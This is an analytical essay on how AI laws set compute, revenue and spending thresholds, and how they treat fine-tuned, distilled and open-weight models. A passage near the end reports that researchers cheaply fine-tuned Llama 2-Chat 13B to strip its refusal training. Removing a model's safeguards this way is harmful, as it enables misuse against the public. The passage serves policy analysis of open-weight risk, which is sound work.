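Sara Hooker, who then led the research group of the AI company Cohere, published a widely discussed critique of compute thresholds in 2024. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes fast, so governments that rely on a fixed number are likely to miss the risks they care about. Cohere sells models to businesses and had an interest in how governments regulate them, but several later developments support her argument.

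Developers keep finding ways to do more with less compute. DeepSeek reported that DeepSeek-V3 outperformed Llama 3.1 405B on most of the benchmarks it used, although DeepSeek pre-trained it with less than a tenth of the compute. Llama is above the EU's compute threshold and DeepSeek-V3 is below it, even though their abilities should put them at least in the same category. The law firm Cravath (2026) expects new model designs to continue this trend, which could make compute thresholds less relevant to what regulators want to achieve.

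A developer can also train a small model on the output of a large one, a method called *distillation*. Suppose a developer trains a 20-billion-parameter model on 5 trillion tokens of worked solutions generated by the 500-billion-parameter model. Training the small model takes 6 × 10^23 operations. Generating the solutions takes another 5 × 10^24, which the EU would include in the total as synthetic data generation. The total of 5.6 × 10^24 is below the EU threshold, even though the small model may have picked up a good deal of what the large model learned from 1.1 × 10^26 operations.

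If one company makes both models, the large one already brings the company under the law. The gap is more serious when a different company does the distilling, perhaps by buying access to the large model and saving its answers. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost exceeded $5 million. A clause like that can catch models that a compute threshold misses, but to apply it, regulators have to find out where a developer got its training data.

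Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a model's training total doesn't include the computing power used to run it. The example model needs about 10^15 operations to write a 1,000-token answer. If its user lets it work through a problem for a million tokens, it needs about 10^18 operations and may solve a problem it would otherwise have failed. Two companies could offer the same model with very different abilities because one gives it much more time to work. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that letting an official update a compute threshold may not help much, because a better one would be hard to choose.

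Developers may also spread training over several sites, which makes the total number of operations harder to check. The legal total stays the same because the law counts operations wherever they happen. But if five cloud companies each supply a fifth of the 1.1 × 10^26 operations, each sees only 2.2 × 10^25 and has no reason to suspect that its customer is training a frontier model under California law. A developer that keeps honest records would still know the total, but an official who suspected that the records were false would have to find all five companies and add up their figures.

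### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler reply that critics expect too much of a compute threshold. They say Hooker raises relevant problems but misses what a threshold is for. They want it to be only a first filter, much as an airport scanner picks out bags for someone to open. Crossing the threshold should give regulators information about the model and make its developer spend money on understanding the risks. A law could require some safeguards before anyone has tested the model, as long as the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary.

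LawAI, a think tank that studies law and AI, takes a similar position in its comments on California's draft report on frontier AI. It considers compute an excellent first filter and capability tests a particularly promising addition. It also recommends combining compute thresholds with exemptions and tiered duties.

A compute threshold may cover some harmless models, which is defensible if the law only requires developers to test them. Suppose a law covers 20 models, and tests costing $500,000 each show that 15 of them are harmless. The law has wasted $7.5 million, which is a small price if one of the other five could have helped someone start a pandemic. The law would be much harder to defend if it also banned all 20 models until their developers had proved them safe.

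Treating the threshold as a first filter is a weaker answer to the complaint that thresholds miss dangerous models, because a small model below the threshold never reaches the tests that would reveal the danger. The EU partly makes up for this by letting the Commission designate models below the threshold, but California's compute threshold has no such backup.

A legislature could add a lower threshold for models it has particular reason to fear. Biden's order set a threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousandth of its general one, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It could therefore have covered a model trained on genomes that was far too small to count as a frontier model under SB 53. But legislators would have to define "mainly biological", and such a threshold works only for dangers they have already thought of.

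Heim and Koessler also discuss *effective compute*, which adjusts the count for better training methods. If a new method gets the same results with a third of the operations, a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations would count as 1.2 × 10^26. This measure reflects a model's ability better than a raw count does, but officials would have to agree with each developer on how much its methods had improved, and the developer would know far more about those methods. Heim and Koessler prefer the raw count as a first filter because officials can check it.

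### How many models the thresholds cover

Public evidence about how many models a compute threshold covers comes mainly from Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates how much compute developers use. By June 2025, Epoch had identified more than 30 models that it believed had passed 10^25 operations. Far fewer had passed 10^26. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is one model above that level, and Epoch put it at about 5 × 10^26. The number of models above each threshold must be higher by now, since a model can't drop below a threshold after training. The number of companies is smaller because a company often releases several models.

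The leading developers seldom publish their training compute, and there seems to be no reliable public estimate for the closed models they released in 2026. This limits how far outsiders can check compliance. Journalists and rivals usually have to guess from reports about data centres whether a model passed 10^26, though a regulator who can demand records may be able to establish it.

In September 2025 Epoch estimated that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, which it had released about six months earlier. GPT-5 was the more capable model on most tests. Epoch attributed this to OpenAI getting better returns from later-stage training, such as reinforcement learning, than from a larger initial training run. It expected OpenAI's next major model to use more compute again.

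This is a problem for anyone who uses compute to rank leading models, because it ranked two models from the same company in the wrong order. It is less of a problem when compute is only a first filter. A gap of two or three times in compute may mean little, but a start-up that trains a model with 3 × 10^23 operations uses hundreds of times less compute than either of those models required, and better methods seldom make up a difference that large in a year or two.

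A threshold close to the frontier can miss a better model trained with less compute. Suppose a company trains one model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations and then a better one with 7 × 10^25. Under SB 53, the company remains a frontier developer because it trained the first model. But the second is not a frontier model, so duties that apply only to frontier models would not cover it. A threshold of 10^25 would cover both. This is the strongest reason for choosing the lower figure, as Anthropic did when it proposed rules for Congress in June 2026.

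### The dispute over 10^25

On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing a draft AI safety bill to members of Congress. The next day David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been President Trump's AI adviser, attacked it on X. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces part of his post and reports that the draft defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10^25 operations. Sacks thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for companies truly at the frontier, but warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups.

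Sacks made a similar complaint on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published what Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes as an outline of possible legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that the threshold would impose costs on smaller firms and independent developers that richer laboratories could absorb more easily. The article puts the training compute of leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

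It gives no source for the 10^27 figure, but it is plausible. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, it takes a little over three years to grow a hundredfold, so the frontier would have been at about 10^25 in mid-2023. Epoch estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. Sacks is therefore probably right that 10^25 no longer marks the frontier. Whether start-ups should worry depends on the rest of the test.

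The draft came from a policy framework that Anthropic published in June. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the framework would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and also either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up could cross 10^25 for $33 million at the prices assumed above, but it would have no duties under this test until it also reached the revenue or spending threshold, which most companies in Silicon Valley never will.

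It is less clear whether the leaked bill contains the same company test. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, attributes the test to the June framework and does not give one for the bill itself. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters the bill represents the framework's proposals, so the drafters probably kept the test. If they left it out, Sacks's warning would be much stronger, because more small companies would go over the compute threshold as computing got cheaper.

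Anthropic defends the framework's thresholds by arguing that they concentrate the duties on models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, The Decoder reports. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company cites Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. The company argues that regulation should guard against catastrophe while protecting innovation. Mythos shows what a leading model could do in 2026, but it is poor evidence about a model trained with 10^25 operations, which may have used a hundredth of the compute.

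Anthropic had faced a broader version of the accusation a year earlier, when Sacks claimed it was using fear to win regulations that would help it and hurt start-ups. Its co-founder Jack Clark replied that simple rules with thresholds protecting start-ups could benefit "the entire ecosystem", as reported in The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Anthropic could gain from rules that burden smaller competitors, and venture capitalists like Sacks profit when start-ups have lower costs, but neither interest determines whom the bill would cover.

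Anthropic's fullest public response to the October leak dealt mainly with other critics. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, listed the four main criticisms of the draft as preemption, the power to block models, "risk thresholds", and whether Anthropic had taken account of that summer's incidents (his list is reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi). He promised to reconsider the risk thresholds, but these were the numbers of deaths and amounts of damage in the definition of catastrophe, so he was not offering to raise the compute line. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 20 October that the company would change the draft after safety advocates complained that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

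Those advocates wanted a stronger bill, and Sacks wanted a narrower one. Raising the compute threshold to 10^26 or 10^27 would address part of his complaint. But if the bill has the company test, start-ups would already be exempt, so the higher threshold would spare hardly any of them. It would mostly benefit large companies, whose smaller and more efficient models would no longer be covered.

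## Setting a threshold by money, and sparing small developers

A compute threshold applies equally to a start-up and Google once each has trained a large enough model. Legislators who want to regulate the start-up more lightly have added financial tests based on one or more of three measures: the cost of a training run, the company's revenue, and its total spending on AI development.

Like compute, the cost of a training run is measured for a single model, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. But a company that owns its chips pays no rent for them, so a cost threshold needs a set price for computing. SB 1047 used the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training.

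Accountants already measure a company's revenue and auditors check it, but revenue shows how much the company sells, which may have little to do with what it is building. Spending on AI development is a better guide to that, because it includes researchers' salaries, failed experiments and models that never reach the public. It is also the easiest of the three measures to dispute, since accountants could reasonably disagree about whether to count a data centre that serves customers by day and trains models at night.

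For now, the developers that these tests spare are small only by the industry's standards. At the chip prices assumed earlier, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $330 million, so only well-funded companies need to be spared. If the price of computing halves every two years, the same run will cost about $10 million in ten years, and many more companies will then depend on the financial test to be spared.

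### How California and New York reached $500 million

SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. A run that size cost about $300 million, so the cost condition would have exempted hardly anyone at first. It was meant for when computing got cheaper. But because it applied to the model's training cost, it would then have exempted large companies as well as start-ups. If the price of 10^26 operations had fallen to $90 million, a company with $20 billion in revenue could have trained a model that size without being covered by the law.

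SB 53 originally had no financial threshold. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July hearing, Senator Wiener agreed to add one because Governor Newsom's expert group had called compute an imperfect basis for deciding whom to regulate. A "large developer" would also need more than $100 million in annual revenue, so that the bill would not place "undue burdens on smaller startups". The committee took the figure from a proposal that Anthropic had published nine days earlier and gave no other reason for choosing it.

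By September the figure had risen to $500 million. A second analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the increase among several changes made to address opponents' concerns, again without explaining the number. The same amendments split developers into two tiers. Those above both thresholds would have the full set of duties, and those above only the compute threshold a basic set. The committee reasoned that the better-resourced companies could take on more, while every frontier developer should still meet some minimum.

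The September changes therefore helped some developers and burdened others. A company with a frontier model and $300 million in revenue would have had full duties under the July amendments but has only basic ones under the Act. One with $60 million would have had no duties under the amendments but has the basic ones under the Act.

Three trade groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet, still objected in a joint letter. They argued that the bill should focus on "model risk, not developer size", because small companies can build dangerous models too. They said little about the basic tier, which already covered small developers of frontier models. They also repeated the California report's example of DeepSeek, which doesn't help their argument much. DeepSeek-V3 took about a thirtieth of the compute that California's threshold requires, so that model wouldn't have brought the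 company under SB 53 even without a revenue test.

The groups do have a point about the heavier duties. Newsom made a similar one in his message vetoing SB 1047, when he warned that "focusing only on the most expensive and large-scale models" could give the public a false sense of security. The law he signed a year later applies its full duties only to companies with both a very large model and high revenue.

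New York copied California's figure. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the legislature's version of the RAISE Act defined a large developer by more than $100 million of spending on compute, and that Governor Hochul's amendments replaced this with $500 million in revenue. The forum thinks the old test might have covered more companies. It would have covered some that the revenue test does not, such as a laboratory that spent $150 million training frontier models and sold nothing.

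Gluck points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities, regardless of their finances, to the extent that they do academic research, while California has no such exemption. The difference is slight while a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train, but it could matter to university groups when the price falls.

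### The federal tests

The discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 used the states' figure. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the draft defined large frontier developers as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Seven weeks later, the FRONTIER Act replaced that threshold with two tiers, each with a revenue condition and a spending condition.

The bill's text in the U.S. House of Representatives defines a *large* frontier developer as one that has had both more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous thirty-six months. A *very large* one has had both more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the same period.

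Spread over three years, $50 million is about $17 million a year, a thirtieth of California's figure. The spending condition mostly determines which developers fall in the lower tier. It requires an average of about $333 million a year, roughly the assumed price of one training run at the compute threshold.

The June framework from Anthropic (2026) would cover developers that either earn at least $500 million a year in AI revenue or spend at least $1 billion a year on AI research. The revenue figure would rise with inflation. The framework has no basic tier for developers that meet neither condition.

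### Four firms under three tests

Four hypothetical firms show how much the choice of test matters. Each has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and so meets the compute threshold in all three schemes. The retailer sells no AI products, and the young firm made its first sales last year.

| Developer | Revenue last year | AI spending over three years | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
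|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established laboratory | $20 billion | $40 billion | Large | Very large | Covered |
| Laboratory with no revenue | None | $4 billion, including $2 billion last year | Basic duties | Basic duties | Covered |
| Retailer | $80 billion | $400 million | Large | Basic duties | Not covered |
| Young firm | $60 million | $1.2 billion, including $600 million last year | Basic duties | Large | Not covered |

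All three tests cover the established laboratory, but otherwise their results have little in common. California's test puts the retailer in the same tier as the established laboratory because of its grocery revenue. It puts the laboratory with no revenue in the basic tier, although that laboratory has spent ten times as much on AI as the retailer.

Covering the retailer is the less serious mistake. Its frontier model could be stolen or misused like any other, and with $80 billion in revenue it can afford to write a safety framework. If the model is unremarkable, California will have required some unnecessary paperwork.

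Missing the laboratory could matter a lot more. It may have no revenue because it keeps its models to itself while it works on something more ambitious. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they manage the risks of using models internally and how they protect unreleased models from theft. Those are the main risks at such a laboratory, but without revenue it does not count as a large developer. Even the basic duty to publish a transparency report does not apply until it releases a model.

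Safe Superintelligence may be such a company. Co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, it had reportedly raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025 without selling a product. The public does not know whether it has trained a model above the compute threshold.

The FRONTIER Act also misses the laboratory, because $4 billion of spending does not make up for having no revenue. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill but calls this a loophole. He points out that a research venture could spend well over $10 billion before earning anything and still avoid the top tier. He would change "and" to "or", so that a developer is very large if it passes either the revenue or the spending threshold.

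That would cover the venture he describes, but it would classify the firms in the table poorly. The retailer has far more than $5 billion in revenue, so it would move from the basic duties to the heaviest ones. The laboratory with no revenue would stay where it is, because it has spent less than $10 billion and King's proposal does not change the lower tier. If Congress made the same change to both tiers, the laboratory would become a large developer, but the retailer would still rank above it.

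Dropping the revenue condition and keeping the spending condition would work better. The established laboratory would still count as very large, the laboratory with no revenue and the young firm would both count as large, and the retailer would owe only the basic duties. A revenue condition would spare start-ups from paying for audits before they have customers, but that is a weak reason to keep it for a company that has already found $1 billion to spend on AI.

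Anthropic's framework also avoids both of California's mistakes. It can safely use "or" because it counts only revenue from AI, which excludes the retailer's grocery sales. But it can be hard to decide which revenue comes from AI. If the retailer's website uses a model to recommend products, and customers buy $2 billion of the recommended products, someone could argue that the $2 billion is AI revenue. An advertising company that uses AI to choose every advertisement would find it much harder to separate AI revenue from the rest. The framework's scope provisions do not define AI revenue, and a statute would have to.

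The tests also disagree about the young firm, and here it is harder to say which is right. The answer depends on how close the firm's model is to the frontier, which a financial test doesn't measure. The firm has spent $1.2 billion, so it isn't small, but the established laboratory has spent more than thirty times as much. If the young firm's model is close to the frontier, the FRONTIER Act is right to require more of the firm. If the model is two years behind, it can probably do little that other companies' models can't already do, and the basic duties may be enough.

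### Whose money, and which year

SB 53 adds the revenue of a developer's *affiliates* (broadly, companies under common control) to the developer's own, so that a company like the retailer can't escape the heavier duties by moving its AI team into a subsidiary with no sales.

The FRONTIER Act does the same for revenue and spending, but its definition of an affiliate is oddly drafted. It covers an entity that controls another, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a parent that owns its laboratory directly, which is the simplest and most common kind of affiliate. The drafters can't have meant this, and a judge would probably not read it that way, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding "directly".

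Legislators also have to decide how much ownership amounts to control. A draft federal statute by Ball sets the threshold at 25% of voting interests, but would also count the right to appoint most of the board or any other controlling influence. A numerical rule would stop a rich company from hiding its training runs in a firm it partly owns. It could also cover a start-up because it took an investor's money. If the young firm in the table sold 30% of its votes to the established laboratory, the two would become affiliates, and a law that added their finances together would treat the young firm as a large company. Start-ups might respond by selling non-voting shares.

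Ball's draft also defines spending more narrowly than the FRONTIER Act. It counts money "predominantly attributable" to *frontier* AI research and leaves out some general overheads. The FRONTIER Act counts money attributable to developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating any AI, so a bank that had trained one frontier model would have to include what it spent on fraud-detection software, which has nothing to do with catastrophic risk. But the Act's broad wording makes it harder for a laboratory to relabel its research as something else.

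The period over which a law measures revenue affects how soon it covers a growing company. SB 53 uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A company that earned $200 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would not become a large frontier developer until 1 January 2028, even if it had passed the $500 million threshold by March 2027. AI companies can grow that fast, and nine months is long enough to release several models.

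The FRONTIER Act would cover a developer sooner, because it adds up spending over the previous thirty-six months on the first day of every month. The developer would then have ninety days to publish its safety framework, or until a year after the Act's passage if that came later. The long period also keeps a company in its tier for a while after it cuts its spending, which is sensible when it still has the models that the money paid for. A developer near a threshold would have to check its accounts every month, but this is a minor expense for a company that has spent $1 billion on AI.

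### What a small frontier developer still owes

Under SB 53, a developer with a frontier model but less than $500 million in revenue must publish a short report when it releases the model, with details such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on those uses. The developer must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and it may not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who report dangers. It does not have to write a safety framework.

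California has less power to enforce these duties against smaller developers than to enforce the full set against large ones. The committee's September analysis and Gluck both describe a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for large frontier developers and mention none for smaller ones. A small developer that failed to report an incident might face bad publicity or a lawsuit under another law, but apparently no fine under SB 53.

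The federal bill would be tougher on small developers. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model, including its risk assessments, and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. Breaking the reporting rules could bring a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, and the summary does not limit that penalty to the larger tiers.

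The emergency power to suspend a dangerous model also covers every frontier developer, including the laboratory with no revenue, but someone has to notice the danger first. Very large developers would have a licensed assessor inside the company, who would have seventy-two hours to alert the department to an imminent catastrophic risk. The laboratory would have no such assessor, and if it never released a model, it would publish no release report either, so the department would mostly depend on the laboratory to report its own problems.

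### Whether companies would stay small to avoid the law

A threshold gives companies just below it a reason to stay there. The best-known evidence comes from France, where many labour laws start to apply when a firm has fifty employees. At that size a firm had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff, and follow a special procedure for large layoffs. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found that between 1995 and 2007 far more French firms had forty-nine employees than fifty.

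To work out what this cost, they built a model of an economy in which more productive managers run larger firms. The rules keep some good managers from hiring, so workers end up in less productive firms or out of work. They estimated that the rules had the same cost for firms above the threshold as a 2.3% tax on labour. The economy lost about 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely to offset the extra cost. Workers lost the most. Small firms gained because they faced less competition for staff and customers.

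The estimated loss depends heavily on the model, as the gap between 3.4% and 1.3% shows. The clustering may also be smaller than it looks. Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier (2010) found a much smaller break at fifty employees in French social-security records than in the figures firms gave to the tax authorities, which suggests that some firms had understated their headcount and hired anyway.

The general lesson probably applies to AI, since a manager who knows that one more sale will bring new duties has a reason to hesitate. The French numbers almost certainly do not apply, because France has thousands of firms with around fifty employees, and their combined caution could affect the whole economy. Only a handful of companies have trained frontier models, and fewer still have revenue close to $500 million.

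The French rules also differ in that their cost grows with a firm's payroll, while writing a safety framework costs about the same whether a company's revenue is $500 million or $5 billion. Suppose the full duties in California cost an extra $2 million a year, and a company keeps 20 cents of each additional dollar of revenue as profit. Staying below the threshold saves the company money only if its revenue would otherwise be less than $510 million. A company that could bring in $600 million would give up about $20 million in profit to save $2 million. If the duties cost $20 million instead, any company expecting revenue below $600 million would have a reason to hold back, so the problem would grow if legislators made the duties heavier without adding tiers.

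Investors make holding back even less attractive because they value young AI companies largely for their growth. A founder who turned away customers to avoid writing a safety framework would have trouble raising more money.

Spending is easier to adjust than revenue, because a company can postpone a training run or describe part of its budget as something other than AI research. Anthropic's framework gives a company more reason to do this than a tiered law would, because all its duties begin at once when spending reaches $1 billion a year. A developer planning to spend $1.02 billion might well find a way to spend $990 million. The delayed research would matter little to the public, but the public would also lose every safety report the framework would have required from that company.

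The revenue condition in the FRONTIER Act's lower tier may be the easiest to avoid. The laboratory with no revenue could stay out of that tier by selling no more than $50 million worth of products in three years, which is barely 1% of what it spends. It could do this by giving its first product away or by continuing to use its models only for its own research. Limiting its sales would be a small sacrifice if it wanted to keep outside auditors away from its work.

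## Deciding who is responsible when a model is modified or released openly

Most small AI companies use a model that somebody else trained instead of paying for a large training run. They *fine-tune* it, which means training it a little further on examples of the work they want it to do. Many start from an *open-weight* model, whose developer has published its weights (the parameters that training adjusts) for anyone to download. A frontier law could cover a few laboratories or thousands of companies that build on their models, depending on how it treats modified models.

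### Two readings of SB 53

Under SB 53, a model's compute total must include the original training run and later modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". This is clear enough when one laboratory improves its own model in stages, but much less so when one company trains the model and another modifies it.

Suppose a start-up downloads an open model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. It spends $200,000 training the model further to answer pharmacists' questions about drug interactions. At the chip prices assumed earlier, that buys 6 × 10^22 operations. If the original training counts toward the start-up's total, the total is 2.0006 × 10^26 operations and the start-up has become a frontier developer. If only its own computing counts, it has reached 0.06% of the threshold.

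Lawyers and commentators disagree about which reading is right. Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post written before the bill passed, says companies have no duties if they fine-tune someone else's model. A reader replied by quoting the sentence about computing power and asking why the original training run wouldn't count. Curl (2025) writes in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* that the statute seems to require the cumulative count. The law firm Nelson Mullins leans the same way in its compliance guide, which advises companies to list every model they have trained, fine-tuned or modified and estimate the cumulative compute.

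The text supports arguments on both sides. In the version on Counsel Stack, a frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model "with respect to which the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing to meet the threshold. The start-up itself has used only 6 × 10^22 operations. Courts try not to treat words in a statute as redundant, and "the person has used" would add little if training any frontier model were enough. But the definition also refers to the specifications for a frontier model, which include the sentence about the original run.

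The second reading fits the words a little better. The pharmacists' model would be a frontier model, but the start-up would not be a frontier developer. This reading leaves an awkward gap, because a frontier model can have no frontier developer. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated company adds 2 × 10^25, the total is above the threshold, but neither company has used 10^26 operations itself.

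In California, the start-up would owe only the basic duties and apparently could not be fined for neglecting them. A large company could owe more. Curl gives the example of Airbnb, which makes extensive use of Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Airbnb fine-tuned a large enough Qwen model for customer service, under the cumulative reading the law could require it to publish a safety framework for catastrophic risk. Airbnb might not know whether the law applied, because Alibaba did not disclose how much compute it used to train Qwen.

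Curl also warns that, under the other reading, companies such as Cursor, which makes programming software, and Harvey, which serves law firms, could fine-tune open models and offer abilities close to the frontier with little oversight. He suggests counting cumulative compute but limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. That would exclude Airbnb, but probably not the pharmacists' start-up, whose whole business is adapting an AI model, unless "substantial" also meant large.

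### Who can settle the question

California's Department of Technology has less power to resolve this than Curl expects. He understands that it can update the definition, but according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it only makes annual recommendations to the legislature, after considering input from groups that include the open-source community. That duty starts on 1 January 2027, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025). An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general adjust definitions by regulation, but legislators removed that power, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted. The attorney general can still choose whom to sue, and a court would then have to decide how to interpret the definition.

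New York's RAISE Act contains the same two sentences in its amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. But New York has created an office in its Department of Financial Services to run the law, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the office can make rules, so it could clear up the question without new legislation. A November 2026 guide in the National Law Review advises companies only that fine-tuning and material modifications "require closer assessment", which gives the start-up little guidance.

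### Drawing a line between the developer and the modifier

California's vetoed SB 1047 dealt with modified models more directly. As first proposed, it would have made the original developer responsible for every derivative, and *Q&A on Proposed SB 1047* said fine-tuners would not need to do anything. This favored start-ups, but the original developer might have been held responsible for a model that someone else had almost completely retrained.

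The drafters then tried a percentage threshold. In the amendment reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a model stopped being a derivative once fine-tuning used more than 25% of the original compute. A later version, summarised in the California State Assembly's *SB 1047*, replaced the percentage with a fixed amount, so that fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations created a new covered model. The final bill also required the fine-tuning to cost more than $10 million, and Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* explains that the original developer remained responsible if it cost less. At the prices assumed here, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $100 million, so the $10 million threshold would have mattered only after the price of computing fell to a tenth of that level.

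Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change. For the model in the example, that threshold is 6.7 × 10^25 operations, about a thousand times what the start-up used. The Commission acknowledged that few modifiers would reach the threshold at first.

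The guidelines also cover modifiers who cannot find out how much compute was used to train the original model. If that model poses systemic risk, their limit is a third of the EU's 10^25 threshold, or 3.3 × 10^24 operations. This solves the problem that Airbnb would have with Qwen, but in the example, the limit for a modifier who does not know the original compute is a twentieth of the limit for one who does.

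Setting the threshold as a fraction of the original model's training compute makes sense if the aim is to decide whose model it mostly is. It works less well as a measure of danger, because the threshold rises with the compute used to train the original. Somebody who modified a model trained with 10^27 operations could use another 3.3 × 10^26 before becoming the modified model's provider in the EU. That is more than three times the compute that makes a model a frontier model in California.

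The FRONTIER Act copies California's sentence about computing but leaves the words "the person has used" out of its definition of a frontier developer. The start-up would therefore have a weaker argument for counting only its own compute. It would also be more exposed to fines, because the federal bill does not limit them to large developers.

The U.S. House text of the bill also defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a model is deployed that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples are adding a feature, letting customers fine-tune the model and releasing its weights. A Commerce Department official would have 180 days after the bill became law to write criteria for these changes. The criteria would help a developer decide when to publish a new report, but the bill does not direct the official to say whether the compute used to train the original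 model counts as the fine-tuner's.

The table applies each rule to the start-up and to a hypothetical programming company that spends about $200 million to further train the same open model.

| Rule | When the modifier becomes responsible | Start-up adding 6 × 10^22 | Programming company adding 6 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act, inherited count | Combined total above 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
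| SB 53 and RAISE Act, own compute only | Own compute above 10^26 | No | No |
| SB 1047, final version | At least 3 × 10^25 added, costing over $10 million | No | Yes |
| EU guideline | More than a third of the original compute added | No | Probably not |
| FRONTIER Act | Unclear | Possibly | Possibly |

SB 1047's fixed amount produces the most sensible results here. The start-up has barely changed the model, while the programming company has used more compute than many developers use to train a whole model and can afford a lawyer. The EU could still treat the programming company as a provider, because the one-third threshold is only indicative, but the company could not be sure of this in advance.

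Distillation is harder to fit into any of these rules because the small "student" model contains none of the large "teacher" model's weights. Curl suggests that officials may need to add the teacher's compute to the student's total. That would cover a laboratory that put most of a frontier model's abilities into a small one. It could also classify a weekend project as a frontier model because its developer trained it on a few thousand answers from a chatbot. The $5 million minimum in New York's earlier distillation clause would have limited this problem, but the final Act has no such clause.

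### Universities that modify models

The academic research exemption in New York's RAISE Act covers only accredited colleges and universities in the state. The Act also exempts Empire AI, a state-backed consortium of research institutions that share a computing centre. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes an earlier version, under which a university would lose its exemption if it later transferred its intellectual property rights to a commercial company. The final text drops that condition, but a company that acquires a model from a university does not gain an exemption.

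While frontier models cost so much to train, the exemption hardly matters if fine-tuners count only the compute they use themselves. If they must also count the compute used to train the original model, the exemption already matters. A professor at Columbia who fine-tuned the open model for a paper would then be exempt, but a professor at a Boston university would not be, even if people used the model in New York.

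The inherited count could have an even stranger result in California, which has no academic exemption. Stanford's annual revenue is far above $500 million, so if one of its laboratories fine-tuned the model for a few hundred dollars, the university could become a large frontier developer and have to publish a safety framework. Legislators almost certainly did not intend this, which is another reason to doubt that reading of the law.

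Under the New York exemption, a university could publish the weights of a dangerous model as part of its research, and the people who downloaded it would be just as able to misuse it as if a company had published it. That risk is small for now, but legislators may want to limit how the exemption applies to public releases as computing gets cheaper.

### What changes when the weights are public

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for suspicious requests, close a criminal's account, fix a safeguard or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, people can download copies and run them on their own machines, where the developer can't see what they do. The developer also can't remove those copies by deleting the original file.

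Users can also remove the safeguards. In 2023 Gade, Lermen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat 13B, a small open model from Meta, to undo the training that made it refuse harmful requests. This cost less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities. Doing the same to a larger model would cost more, but would probably still fall far below the fine-tuning thresholds in SB 1047 or the EU guidelines. These thresholds cover people who modify a model using a lot of computing, but not those who make a cheap change that leaves it much more dangerous.

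An order to suspend a model under the FRONTIER Act's emergency power would have the same limitation. The developer could stop distributing the weights, and perhaps websites hosting them would too, but no order could remove every copy from private computers.

### What the EU exempts, and what the American laws do not

The EU AI Act exempts developers of open general-purpose models from keeping the technical documentation it requires of other developers, and from supplying information to companies that build on the model. They must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data.

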